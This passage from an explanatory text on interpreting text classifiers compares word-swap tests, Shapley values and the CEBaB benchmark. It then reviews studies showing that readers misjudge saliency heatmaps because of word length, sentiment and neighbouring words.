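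Suppose we insert "good" into 100 sentences, ten of which contain "not", and run the toy classifier on them. The logit rises by 2 in the 90 sentences without "not" and falls by 1 in the other ten, so the average change is 1.7. After the insertion, the Shapley value of "good" is 2 in the 90 sentences and 0.5 in the ten, so the average is 1.85. The averages are similar, but the distribution of output changes shows that adding the word lowers the logit in ten sentences. The distribution of Shapley values doesn't show this, because they are all positive.

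This test also takes little compute. It runs the classifier twice per sentence, so 400 sentences take 800 runs, while a single LIME explanation takes 5,000 by default. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 400 sentences has a standard error of 0.05.

Mor and colleagues ran a test of this kind on eight words from their lists of important words. They wrote a short sentence around each word and appended it to every text with the opposite label, then repeated the test after replacing or deleting the word. The table shows how much the classifier's accuracy fell in five of the cases.

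| Appended sentence | Drop with the first word | Drop with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| I was a bit (disappointed / unsatisfied) with this game's performance. | 32% | 2% |
| It is just a (small / usual) item. | 60% | 8% |
| This store contained (classic / board) games. | 52% | 0% |
| People should (support / back) others more. | 62% | 1% |
| I bought (hand / no word) sanitizers. | 44% | 2% |

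Over all eight sentences, the drop in accuracy averaged 52% with the listed word and 3.5% with the alternative. The pair "disappointed" and "unsatisfied" is especially good evidence, because the two words mean nearly the same thing. But Mor and colleagues wrote the sentences by hand, one for each word, so the results depend on their choices. They report only the overall drop, not how the effect varies between texts. An appended sentence also leaves the rest of the text intact, so the test doesn't show how the word interacts with a negation directly before it.

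Insertions can make a text ungrammatical, and the result of a swap depends on the replacement. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, uses human edits to avoid awkward texts. It contains short restaurant reviews and edited versions that change the opinion on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). The difference between a classifier's outputs for the two versions measures the effect of that change on one review, and the average over many pairs estimates the aspect's overall effect. Researchers can then check how closely an explanation method predicts the measured effects.

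These edits usually change several words, so CEBaB can show that a classifier responds to bad service but not how much of the response is due to "rude". Swapping single words works better for a claim about one word than using CEBaB, which is better suited to claims about an opinion that people can express in many ways.

### Finding cues that nobody suspected

A swap test can easily check whether a classifier relies on a particular word, but someone has to choose the word first. Few people would think to test "hand". In the collection of tweets about the coronavirus, combined attributions put it first on Mor and colleagues' list for the positive class, mainly because of hand sanitizer. A swap test on the sentence about sanitizers then confirmed that the word itself has a large effect.

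Attributions may not reveal every such cue, however. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with images in a 2022 paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artifacts in the training images so they could verify that a classifier relied on them. Attribution methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which artifact to look for, especially if it wasn't a visible object, as with a blurred background. The methods also sometimes suggested that a classifier relied on an artifact when it didn't.

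A suspicious word is easier to notice than a blurred background in an image, because the word gets its own score. But a text classifier can also rely on a review's length, the order of its sentences or the absence of a word, and none of these has a token to highlight. Faithfulness tests with known shortcuts require attributions to reliably rank a planted word first. Passing such a test doesn't show that attributions would reveal cues without a token.

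### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Most readers combine scores in their heads by looking at several heatmaps. Schuff and colleagues tested how accurately people read heatmaps. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences with words in various shades of red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The shades were random, so a rating could reflect only the color and the reader's own habits.

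Color had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But readers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger colored area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences and higher ratings to words with strong sentiment. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end" would be important.

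The effect of sentiment matters most for claims about a classifier. If readers overrate words like "superb" at a given shade, they will tend to conclude that the classifier relies on the words they would have used themselves. Looking at more heatmaps won't correct this, because the error is in the same direction every time. The evidence for this effect is less consistent than for word length, however. In a second English study, which used integrated gradients scores, word length still affected the ratings but sentiment had no significant effect. Replacing the colors with bar charts removed the effect of word length, but not most of the others.

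The colors of neighboring words also affect how important a word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023). With random scores, a word's rating moved toward the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, so a strongly colored "New" could make "York" seem more important. Neighbors outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a strongly colored one made the word seem less important.

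With SHAP scores, Jacovi and colleagues again found that neighboring words affected how readers judged a word. Within phrases, though, the influence now came from the word on the right and could be positive or negative, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. But in both experiments, readers could judge a word differently in two sentences even if its score was the same.
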